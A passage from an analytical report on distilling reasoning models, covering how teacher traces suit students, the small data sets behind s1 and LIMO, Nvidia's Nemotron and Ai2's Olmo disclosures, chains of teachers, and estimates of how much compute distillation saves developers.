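Yang, Lai and colleagues explain the differences by how well the traces suit the student. The best traces are ones the student is unlikely to produce but that are still plausible to it. To measure this, they compute each token's surprisal, −log p, where p is the student's probability for it, and its rank among all the tokens the student could have chosen. A trace's score is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks third has a ratio of 3/2.3, or 1.3. A token with a probability of 0.9 ranks first and has a ratio of 9.5, because it teaches the student little. A token with a probability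 of 0.001 that ranks fiftieth has a ratio of 7.2, because it is too unfamiliar to the student.

Across teachers, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with how well the students did. Computing it takes one forward pass of the student over a sample of traces, so a recipient can compare several downloaded teachers without training a student for each. Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have had difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

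### Small students and long traces

The capacity gap seen in pretraining also appears with traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 maths questions. They compared long reasoning traces with short solutions, and a teacher of 72 billion parameters with one of 3 billion. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five maths tests:

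| Student parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces helped only students with at least 7 billion parameters, and the advantage grew quickly with size. The Llama students showed the same pattern. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short solutions worked better than either alone, with an average of 45.9. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) treats small students' difficulty with long traces as an established finding in its literature review.

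However, a small student may only need more examples, or more knowledge of the subject, before long traces become useful. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on MATH-500 after training on a far larger set of mostly long traces. Its base model specialised in mathematics, and Li and colleagues also found that long traces were less of a disadvantage for such models.

Shorter traces save compute, but they can leave out the parts of the teacher's reasoning that help the student. Guha and colleagues removed passages of self-correction, marked by words such as "wait", from 12,000 traces. This cut the average length from 11,593 to 328 tokens and the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 51.4 to 26.3. Keeping only traces of up to 8,192 tokens gave a score of 42.3, although that also left fewer examples and probably easier questions.

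*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a more controlled test with two teachers of the same size and nearly the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. The second teacher had learned to write concisely. When the teachers guided a student's RL, the student reached 58.96% accuracy with the first teacher and 56.88% with the second.

### How little data can be enough

Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, each used about 1,000 difficult, carefully chosen questions. Wu and colleagues had QwQ-32B answer the s1 questions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 67.5%. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on about 800,000 samples, scored 65.6%. DeepSeek's student scored higher in DeepSeek's own tests, so the small lead means little, but the two models are comparable in mathematics.

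Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took Wu and colleagues about nine hours on eight H800s, or about 72 chip-hours. Generating 1,000 traces takes about 18 H100-hours at the rate QwQ-32B wrote those for OpenThoughts 3. If somebody else has already found the right questions, the recipient needs around 90 chip-hours in total, compared with more than 6,000 for DeepSeek's student.

One explanation is that the base model already had most of the skill and the traces taught it when and how to use it. Li and colleagues' finding that training on long traces mostly changed the student's use of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but" fits this explanation. Larger models also seem to need fewer traces, as one would expect if they already know more. The 1,000-example results come from students with at least 14 billion parameters, while Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student reached 34% on AIME 2024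 with 12,000 traces, 54% with 100,000 and 69% with 1.2 million.

The students' reasoning can also be fragile. Guha and colleagues tested versions of a simple word problem that could all be solved the same way. A 32-billion-parameter student solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. QwQ-32B's results also varied widely, so students may inherit some of this weakness from the teacher.

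A recipient might not need a stronger teacher if it already has the skill. The AI company CTGT tested this in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained one copy of the American open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they call the more advanced model, to improve its financial reasoning. A second copy received hints about its mistakes and learned from its own corrected answers. The second copy matched the one taught by DeepSeek in every repetition of the experiment. With an 8,000-token limit, it scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test, ahead of Kimi K3 with 81.9%.

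CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it released the model and sells AI to financial companies. The length limit also disadvantages models that reason at greater length. Still, the comparison between the two copies is the right control, and most distillation studies lack one. Without it, a company would credit the whole improvement to the Chinese teacher, even though the teacher's contribution beyond self-distillation was about zero.

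Self-distillation can also look more effective than it is. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a model with access to additional information taught a copy of itself. With reasoning switched on, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained 7.4 points, but larger models, up to 14 billion, gained at most 2.2. With reasoning switched off, the copy improved because it had learned to reason anyway, which did not require the additional information.

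Both tests used students that already knew how to write long traces, so they don't show that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could have taught itself to do so. DeepSeek's long RL run on the base version of that model fell far short of its distilled student, which suggests that even a skill the model already has can take a lot of compute to bring out. In such cases, a thousand traces can save a recipient most of an RL run. The saving depends on what the student knows and how well RL would have worked, and hardly at all on how much compute went into the teacher.

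### Rewriting traces and reusing old ones

A developer can try to make traces more suitable for the student by rewriting their reasoning. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) did this with 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Fable 5. Wang first trained a generator on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the student's family. The generator learned to take a question and an answer and write the reasoning between them as a Qwen model would. A second model, the critic, learned to distinguish real Qwen traces from generated ones, and Wang then trained the generator to produce traces that the critic would classify as real.

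Wang kept Fable 5's answers, replaced its reasoning with generated traces, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student on the result. The student scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable 5's own reasoning. Wang suspects that the student learned more easily from a familiar style.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Wang trained each student once, and the student taught with Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66% to 34% during training before recovering, so a lead of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance. The lead on the second test is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint. Traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, which were certainly in the family style, gave scores of only 47% and 25%. Wang, an independent researcher, also promotes a paid-for or partner-backed data service alongside the method. If the result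 holds up, closed models that hide their reasoning could still be good teachers, and open-weight models would lose part of their advantage.

Developers usually discard the huge number of attempts a teacher writes during RL, then run the finished teacher again to write traces for students. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) trained students on the saved attempts instead. Students that imitated randomly chosen correct attempts did worse than students trained on new traces, by 2.0 points in mathematics and 4.4 in coding, because many of the attempts came from early in the teacher's training.

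They did better by using data that the RL run had already recorded. The student first imitates answers to questions that the teacher always solved. It then learns from questions that the teacher solved only sometimes, using pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(correct) / p₀(correct)) − log(p(incorrect) / p₀(incorrect))])

where p is the student's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability at the start of this stage, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the incorrect one. From the available attempts, Tiwari and colleagues chose those to which the teacher had given the highest probability, since students tended to find them likely too.

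On average, these students, which needed no new text from the teacher, scored 0.4 points lower in mathematics and 0.9 points higher in coding than students trained on new traces. The experiments used teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters and students with 1.2 to 4 billion. They avoided generating only 76 million tokens. The reduction in computation could be much larger for a model such as R1, since creating its fine-tuning data took about three quarters of the chip-hours for distilling the 32-billion-parameter student. Outsiders can benefit only if the developer publishes the attempts along with their rewards and probabilities, as Tiwari and colleagues did.

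### Published traces as a second release

Releasing a teacher's weights saves recipients the compute of training it, and publishing a dataset of its traces also saves them the compute of running it. With the dataset, the term 2 × Nₜ × D drops out of the formula for the recipient's compute, leaving only the student's training.

For OpenThoughts 3, generating the traces with QwQ-32B took 22,000 H100-hours, and training the 7-billion-parameter student took 25,000 hours on A100s, an older chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed. Generation therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the total compute, and anyone who downloads the dataset avoids that part. Training takes a larger share when the student is larger and the dataset is smaller. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* gives 2,880 H100-hours for training a 32-billion-parameter student on 114,000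 published traces.

The saving in money may be smaller than one would expect from the chip-hours. Guha and colleagues paid about $300 through DeepSeek's API for each set of 31,600 R1 traces. At that price, 1.2 million traces would cost about $11,400. Later users also benefit from the 1,000 experiments behind the dataset. If each experiment had needed a new set of traces, the traces alone would have cost up to about $300,000.

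Guha and colleagues searched a large collection of web pages for long reasoning traces and found few like those a reasoning model produces. Their dataset works across model families. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from about 5% to 37% on AIME 2024 after training on 100,000 of the examples.

Developers also build new datasets from old ones. In the second OpenThoughts dataset, 600,000 of the million examples came from OpenR1-Math. Even with these datasets, a recipient still has to run the teacher to get answers to its own questions or to score text that a student generates.

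## What released model families disclose about their teachers

Some developers publish their training data and name the models that generated it. Nvidia does this for most of the data behind its Nemotron models. According to Interconnects, Nemotron is one of the few model families with open post-training datasets, and it is largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Disclosures like Nvidia's cover much larger models than the experiments above, but Nvidia built these models to perform well rather than to measure how much a teacher contributes.

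### Nvidia's Nemotron 3

The largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on examples written mostly by other companies' open models. These are the main sets whose teachers Nvidia names:

| Skill | Teachers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 3.7 million, plus proofs |
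| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 million |
| Chip design code | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.2 million |
| Working in a terminal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370,000 |
| GPU code | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | 100,000 |
| Web search | GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM 5.1 | 21,700 from GPT-OSS-120B, others not given |
| Fixing software issues | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B | not given |
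| Chat | GLM-5 | not given |

Of the named teachers, GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI and the rest come from Chinese companies. Nvidia says only that "a strong model" produced the examples in another set, which covers office work.

Fine-tuning ran over 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens and then 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens, or about 70 billion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.35% of the 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for pretraining. If a model of R1's size had written all of those tokens, generating them would have added about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generation could have taken more than that because Nvidia discarded much of the text. For GPU code, for example, the teachers wrote several candidates for each task, and Nvidia kept the fastest one that compiled and gave correct results.

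The outside teachers supplied only the starting point for the rest of post-training. Nvidia next applied RL across many subjects, trained more than ten specialists of its own, and merged them into the student through on-policy distillation. It then repeated the last two steps. The finished model's scores therefore reflect both distillation from DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models and Nvidia's own RL.

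Teachers contributed far more text to pretraining than to fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a smaller Nvidia model that uses 3.2 billion parameters per token and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small Alibaba model, rewrite web pages of medium to high quality, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nano's SFT stage had room for at most 220 billion tokens, about a tenth as many. Whether this rewriting counts as distillation depends on the definition, because the student learns to predict the teacher's words, but most of the content comes from whoever wrote the page.

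The compute needed for rewriting on this scale is no longer negligible compared with training the student. Generating 2.1 trillion tokens with 3 billion active parameters takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.6% of Nano's pretraining, not counting the compute for reading the original pages. The share of chip-hours is probably larger. If the chips reached 40% of their peak in pretraining and 2% to 10% in generation, as assumed for R1 above, rewriting took about 10% to 50% as many chip-hours as pretraining. With a teacher as large as R1, it would have taken more chip-hours than pretraining, which may be why Nvidia used a small model.

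*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia distilled the two newest models in the family, Super and Lightning, from its own models. Each trained for 1 trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as its teacher. Super uses 12 billion parameters per token, and its teacher, Ultra, uses 55 billion. Training Super on that text takes 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and running Ultra over it takes 1.1 × 10²³. By the break-even rule from the scaling-law experiments, this saves compute only if training on 1 trillion tokens with the teacher works as well as training on at least 2.5 trillion without it. Nvidia may well have had other reasons to use distillation, such as getting more out of its best text.

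### What Nvidia's ablations measure

Nobody has trained a version of Nemotron without the outside teachers, so the training compute they saved across the whole family is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a few ablations, experiments in which Nvidia added one dataset to a partly trained model and checked what changed.

In one experiment, Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B to turn statements from Wikipedia into quiz questions, then mixed these into the last 100 billion tokens of a Nano training run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. In another experiment, adding a collection of legal datasets, many of them written or cleaned by Qwen3-235B-A22B, raised the average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6% to 74.7%.

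Ten points is a large effect for a change of data, but the ablations vary the subject matter together with the teacher. The legal collection includes regulations and court opinions that no model wrote. The quiz questions come from an encyclopedia that was already in the training data, so Qwen mostly restated the same facts in the format of the test. A fair control would have used questions written by Nvidia's own model or generated from templates.

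The results also can't be converted into an amount of compute. To do that, Nvidia would have had to keep training the model without the new data until it reached 50.2%, and count the extra tokens. The model might have needed trillions, or might never have reached that score.

The disclosures discussed below have the same gap.

### Olmo 3 and the price of synthetic data

Ai2, an American research institute that publishes its training data and code, used a mix of open and closed teachers for its Olmo models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Olmo 3's SFT set has 20 billion tokens and that a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. Nano's SFT set is about ten times as large as Olmo 3's.

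The best evidence that distillation at full scale takes a lot of compute comes from Olmo 3. Its developers used millions of GPU hours for synthetic data, on the Frontier supercomputer and through cloud credits. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, a much larger model, in 2.7 million GPU hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Frontier's chips are slower than DeepSeek's, but they are closer than earlier distillation would suggest, since distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student took only a few thousand hours.

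The finished SFT set can't account for most of those hours. Generating all 20 billion tokens with a teacher of R1's size would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4,000 to 21,000 H800 hours at 2% to 10% utilisation. Even if Ai2 discarded nine samples out of ten, the total would probably be well below a million hours. The rest must have gone into other work. Lambert describes most distillation as using many tokens from a model to process and refine existing data, which takes a lot of compute to produce a small amount of good text. Some of the hours presumably also went into experiments that led nowhere.

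Lambert writes that Ai2 had neither the GPUs nor the cash for this and relied on research credits. A developer without such credits could download the same teachers and still get much less training data from them.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It began post-training by fine-tuning the model on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It then ran RL with more than 30 million attempts, five to six times as many as in R1-Zero's training.

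Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in the "final training phase". That is loosely right, since post-training comes last, but readers could take it to mean that the data was used at the very end. The company says that training on Kimi's text came at the start of post-training and took a small fraction of the compute, while the majority went into RL. This must mean the majority of post-training compute, because RL could have used more compute than pretraining only if the average attempt had run to more than a million tokens.

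The teacher, Kimi K2.5, does not seem to have taken more compute to train than the student, Inkling. NVIDIA says K2.5 was made by continuing to pretrain an earlier base model on about 15 trillion tokens. Assuming K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, as its successor K2.6 does, that stage took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the earlier base model took the same amount, the total would be about half of Inkling's.

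Inkling matched or beat its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on most of the tests in Thinking Machines' own comparison. It scored 77.6% to Kimi K2.5's 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 63.8% to 51.3% on a test of work in a terminal. Kimi K2.5 scored higher on a few tests, including a set of very hard questions that models may answer with the help of tools (50.2% to 46.0%). Copying the teacher could hardly have produced these results on its own. RL was probably the main cause, since Thinking Machines reports that reasoning scores rose steadily throughout the RL run, but the company published no score from just after the fine-tuning.

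Thinking Machines Lab didn't publish the number of tokens Kimi generated or the names of the other teachers. Under a heading for synthetic data, its *Training Data Documentation* states that the company generates and uses such data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in that document and thought the model card was much shorter than is usual for an American laboratory. Nvidia disclosed more than Thinking Machines Lab, whose disclosures about Inkling contain one informative sentence.

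### Small and narrow students

For a developer with very few chips, other people's synthetic data can make up a large part of the training. *Nautile-370M* (Chenebaux, 2026) describes a model with 371 million parameters, trained on 64 TPU chips that Google lent for 30 days. Training began with about 350 billion tokens of educational web pages, followed by about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH, a published collection of model-written reasoning. Chenebaux also had GPT-OSS and Mistral models write 4 million documents in the style of SYNTH, choosing the teacher by task difficulty and showing it the five most similar SYNTH examples each time.

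Nautile averages 35.7% over 11 benchmarks, and the best of four other models of similar size averages 33.3%. That model trained on 28 trillion tokens and Nautile on about 0.8 trillion, so Nautile used about a thirty-third of the compute, which looks like a large saving.

Much of this factor comes from leaving out compute such as the teacher's. Nautile's own training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Any teacher that uses more than about 3.6 billion parameters per token would have needed more than that just to write SYNTH, which Chenebaux got for free. The average also hides big differences. Nautile solves 2.4% of the problems in MATH-500, while another model in the comparison solves 18.8%, and it follows instructions far less reliably than two of the others. Nautile also has an unusual architecture. Chenebaux's scoring marked any response with several candidate answers as wrong, which may have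 lowered some models' scores more than others. Chenebaux judged the 4 million documents "critical" but did no run without them.

RL improved Nautile, a small model, only slightly. The model started at 28.0% on GSM8K, and ordinary GRPO made its reasoning worse. A stage with Mistral Large 3 as the judge added one point, a modified GRPO added 2.4, and training on the model's own correct answers added another 2.1. This fits DeepSeek's experience that small models gain more from a teacher's text than from their own RL.

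Distilling a narrow skill takes very little compute. KordAI made *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B*, a Thai–English translation model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 8,000 translations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the teacher's reasoning. Even if each pair were 1,000 tokens long, one pass through the set would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 15 minutes on one H100.

Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a similar case. Before distillation, the smaller model answered in Thai when asked for Lao. Afterwards it reached 93% of the teacher's score in Lao translation and kept its ability in Thai. Together AI sells the service it used for this, so the example is also an advertisement. The example also shows that FLOP are a poor measure of some benefits. A developer without the teacher would have lacked enough good Lao text, and more chips would not have helped much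 with that. A user who only wanted Lao translations could get better ones from Kimi itself, but the student is cheaper to run.

### Chains of teachers

Several of the open teachers named above may have learned from closed models. In its accusation, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert estimates that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. That is several times as many tokens as in Ultra's whole SFT stage. The exchanges were aimed at coding and tool use, the skills that MiniMax's models then taught Nemotron.

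So part of what Nvidia's student models learned from MiniMax could originally have come from Claude, and the same goes for what Inkling learned from Kimi. The link is plausible but unproven. Anthropic's figures count exchanges and don't identify which models trained on them, and a large number of exchanges doesn't prove a large effect.

Closed developers also learn from one another. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." Labs in the United States and China also use each other's models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

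Nvidia's published datasets let other developers train on the outputs of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without running them. *EngGPT2* (2026), which its developers present as sovereign AI, was trained partly on an Nvidia dataset generated with DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, whose terms pass on conditions from the DeepSeek and Alibaba licences. Shekswess's hobby-scale project, *tiny reasoning language model*, used about 78,000 traces, just over half from an Nvidia collection of R1's reasoning and a quarter from OpenThoughts 3. The pretraining data of R1's base model also contained OpenAI answers, so the chain from OpenAI's models to this one involves at least four developers.

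The test proposed earlier measures a model's contribution to the last student in a chain by how much more compute the final developer would have needed without that model. This works when every model in the chain is indispensable, but it gives odd results when teachers can replace each other, as Nemotron's often can. Suppose Nvidia needs 10 units of compute to teach a model software repair with both MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder as teachers, 12 with either one alone, and 50 with neither. Removing either teacher adds 2 units, while removing both adds 40. The two individual contributions total 4 units, a tenth of what the teachers save together, and no rule for dividing the other 36 units between them is more correct than another.

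The first good open teacher for a skill can save recipients a lot of compute, but the tenth saves them very little, even if its developer used far more compute to train it. By 2026 a developer that wanted traces in mathematics or code could choose among half a dozen open models, so any single new release probably passes on little compute through distillation unless it can do something the others can't. The same reasoning applies to a teacher's own teacher. If Claude had been unavailable, MiniMax might have used another closed model, and Nvidia's data would have come out much the same.

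### Reasoning without a teacher's traces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest example of a model that learned to reason without reasoning traces from humans or other models. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. A developer with a strong base model can therefore train a reasoning model without a teacher, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

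R1-Zero is not a perfectly clean example of a model trained without a teacher, because the training data for its base model, V3-Base, included answers generated by OpenAI models. The same is probably true of any base model trained on recent web pages. But long reasoning traces were rare on the web, so R1-Zero can't have copied much of its method.

R1-Zero gives a rough idea of how much compute a bootstrap like Inkling's saves. Its RL took 101,000 H800 hours. Inkling's pretraining would have taken about 7.8 million hours on the same chips at 40% utilisation. If Thinking Machines would otherwise have needed a run like R1-Zero's, fine-tuning on Kimi's data saved the equivalent of about 1.3% of the pretraining chip-hours, but only about 0.05% of the pretraining FLOP. Both figures are overestimates, because the bootstrap replaces only the early part of such a run, when the model rarely earns a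 reward.

The estimate could also be too low. R1-Zero learned mathematics, code and science. Inkling's post-training also covers long tasks that use tools, where attempts take longer and an untrained model may almost never succeed, so RL from scratch could be much slower. No model described here provides a comparison for those skills.

### Looking for an undisclosed teacher

When a developer doesn't name its teachers, an outsider can try to infer them from the student's text. A simple test uses the student's probabilities. For a set of answers y written by the suspected teacher, it compares how likely the student finds them with how likely a similar model with no connection to that teacher does:

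score = average of [log p(y | student) − log p(y | unrelated model)]

If a student scores well above its other results for one suspected teacher, that is evidence that it learned from that model. The test requires the student's weights or a service that reveals its probabilities. With a closed student, an investigator has to look instead for writing habits it shares with the suspect, such as favourite phrases or a tendency to name another company when asked who made it.

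Developers can remove such marks, sometimes without meaning to hide anything. Nvidia noticed that some teachers wrote as if they belonged to a particular country, so it deleted traces containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party" from Nano's data. It also removed what it calls model-specific idiosyncrasies from one set of Qwen's reasoning. RL blurs the marks further. During Inkling's RL run, its reasoning became terser and lost much of its grammar, although the reward did not directly encourage this. As a result, a student can stop sounding like a teacher it learned a lot from.

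False alarms are just as likely a problem. A model may resemble Claude because its training data included Claude's answers from the web or a public dataset that Claude helped to write, or because its open teacher had learned from Claude. The score is high in each case, but only a developer that trained directly on Claude's outputs would have broken Anthropic's terms.

A test for a given teacher's students can have error rates that sound low and still be wrong about many of the models it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of the students and wrongly flags 10% of other models. If one model in ten is a student, half of the models it flags are not students. Even a correct result shows only that the teacher's text got into the training data somewhere. Anyone counting compute would also need to know how much text there was, and the result doesn't show whether it was 8,000 examples or 2 trillion tokens.

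## Estimates of how much compute distillation saves a developer

Developers rarely disclose enough numbers to calculate a saving, so analysts have tried to estimate it from outside. The fullest attempt is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), which examines whether AI companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are in that position, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

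A company with less compute than its competitors can invent better methods, copy theirs, or train on the output of their models. Epoch AI expects the first two to help companies with more compute about as much as those with less, because staff and ideas move in both directions and testing an idea takes compute. Training on a stronger model's output mainly helps a company that has no such model of its own. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

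### From test scores to compute

The clearest evidence for that guess is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5 models. According to Epoch AI, matching the distilled models' performance without a teacher would take several times as much pretraining compute for GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude more for MATH.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists scores for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned models that show how such figures arise. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scores about 49% on GPQA, as do Alibaba's 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. If Alibaba trained every size on the same 18 trillion tokens, those two models took four to ten times as much pretraining compute as the student. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter student slightly beats Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model, which took almost fifty times as much pretraining compute under the same assumption.

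Alibaba has no model comparable to the larger students. Its models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both score 83.1% on MATH, while DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student scores 93.9%. Extrapolating from Alibaba's scores, reaching that level would take an enormous increase in compute, if it happened at all. The estimated savings of orders of magnitude on MATH therefore mostly reflect that larger pretraining runs had almost stopped improving scores on this test.

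*DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning these students on written samples, so a footnote in Epoch AI's essay is wrong to say that DeepSeek trained them on R1's probabilities. The mistake doesn't affect the essay's estimate, which depends only on the students' scores. But the training method does affect who could repeat the result, because matching probabilities would have required R1's weights.

The choice of base models also inflates the saving a little. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Before any distillation from R1, the specialised 7-billion-parameter base scored 55.4% on MATH, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). The general bases scored 49.8% at 7 billion parameters and 55.6% at 14 billion, so specialisation raised the score about as much as doubling the model's size. That effect is too small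 to explain a factor of fifty, and it doesn't apply to the 14-billion-parameter student, which started from a general base.

A much larger part of the apparent saving comes from comparing models that reason at length with models that don't. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base with RL, without R1 traces, and the resulting model scored 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's version of the same size scored 83.1% and 49.5%, and the distilled student scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The companies' tests were not quite identical, but RL alone seems to account for about three quarters of the student's improvement over Alibaba's version in mathematics and a little under half in science.

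The estimated saving in chip-hours depends heavily on whether distillation is compared with more pretraining or with RL. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter base took about 2.4 million H800 hours by the earlier calculation. If R1's traces were worth a fourfold increase in pretraining, they saved the student's developer about 7 million hours. Compared with RL, they saved at least 8,000 to 70,000 hours, which is a hundredth of that or less. The RL comparison is more relevant for mathematics and code, since any competent developer now knows how to run RL on them.

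### Savings across many skills

Epoch AI found it suspicious that the saving varied so much between the two tests, so it looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Its main example is Olmo 3, which it says outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 used other methods besides distillation to train Olmo 3, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

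*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that its model narrows the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size. On the paper's 16 tests, the latest 32-billion-parameter version beats Qwen3-32B on seven and loses on nine. It is well ahead on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (68.1% to 37.3%), but well behind on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). The two models are roughly level overall, so the comparison is still useful, but the ratio of six applies to a near match.

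Six is an upper bound only if Ai2's other methods were at least as good as Alibaba's. If they were worse, distillation could have been worth more. Additional text also brings diminishing returns at this scale, so a small improvement in quality can replace a large number of tokens.

The token count also leaves out the compute Ai2 used to produce synthetic data. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, or just under a million chip-hours. At the same rate, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.4 million chip-hours. The apparent saving is therefore about 5.4 million chip-hours, but Ai2 had used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3. Some of those hours were on slower chips, and Alibaba presumably generated synthetic text too, so the actual saving is unknown and could be much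 less than sixfold.

Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's small "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI adds that the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. These comparisons are weak evidence about training compute, as Epoch AI partly concedes. A model with a third of the parameters saves two thirds of the training compute only if it is trained on the same amount of text, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much text it uses. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher models.

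Ettinger and colleagues' results provide a better test of breadth, although they did not design it as one. They evaluated two models trained from the same base model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's student. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Skill | Alibaba's version | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 24.1 | 69.4 |
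| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA | Science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat | 81.9 | 26.2 |

Training on R1's traces greatly improved the model's reasoning, but it added little or nothing to its knowledge and left it worse at chat and at following instructions. Those losses are partly because DeepSeek left out several stages of training that Alibaba had used for its own version. Distillation can save a developer a great deal of compute on a mathematics model but almost none on adding factual knowledge, so no single multiplier describes all the results in this table.

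Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 12.3% of Z.ai's research and development compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's, so even a real saving of several times in a training run would narrow the overall compute gap by a smaller factor. If a teacher made those runs as productive as runs five times larger, Z.ai would have needed about 1.5 times its total budget to get the same results without the teacher, and MiniMax about 1.9 times. A tenfold gap would shrink to between fivefold and sevenfold. The effect would be larger if ready-made traces also let the companies skip some experiments.

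### The case for a large effect

US companies and officials usually put the effect higher than this, though they are referring to closed teacher models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic says competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. It also says that rapid advances by the Chinese laboratories it accuses depend "in significant part" on American models.

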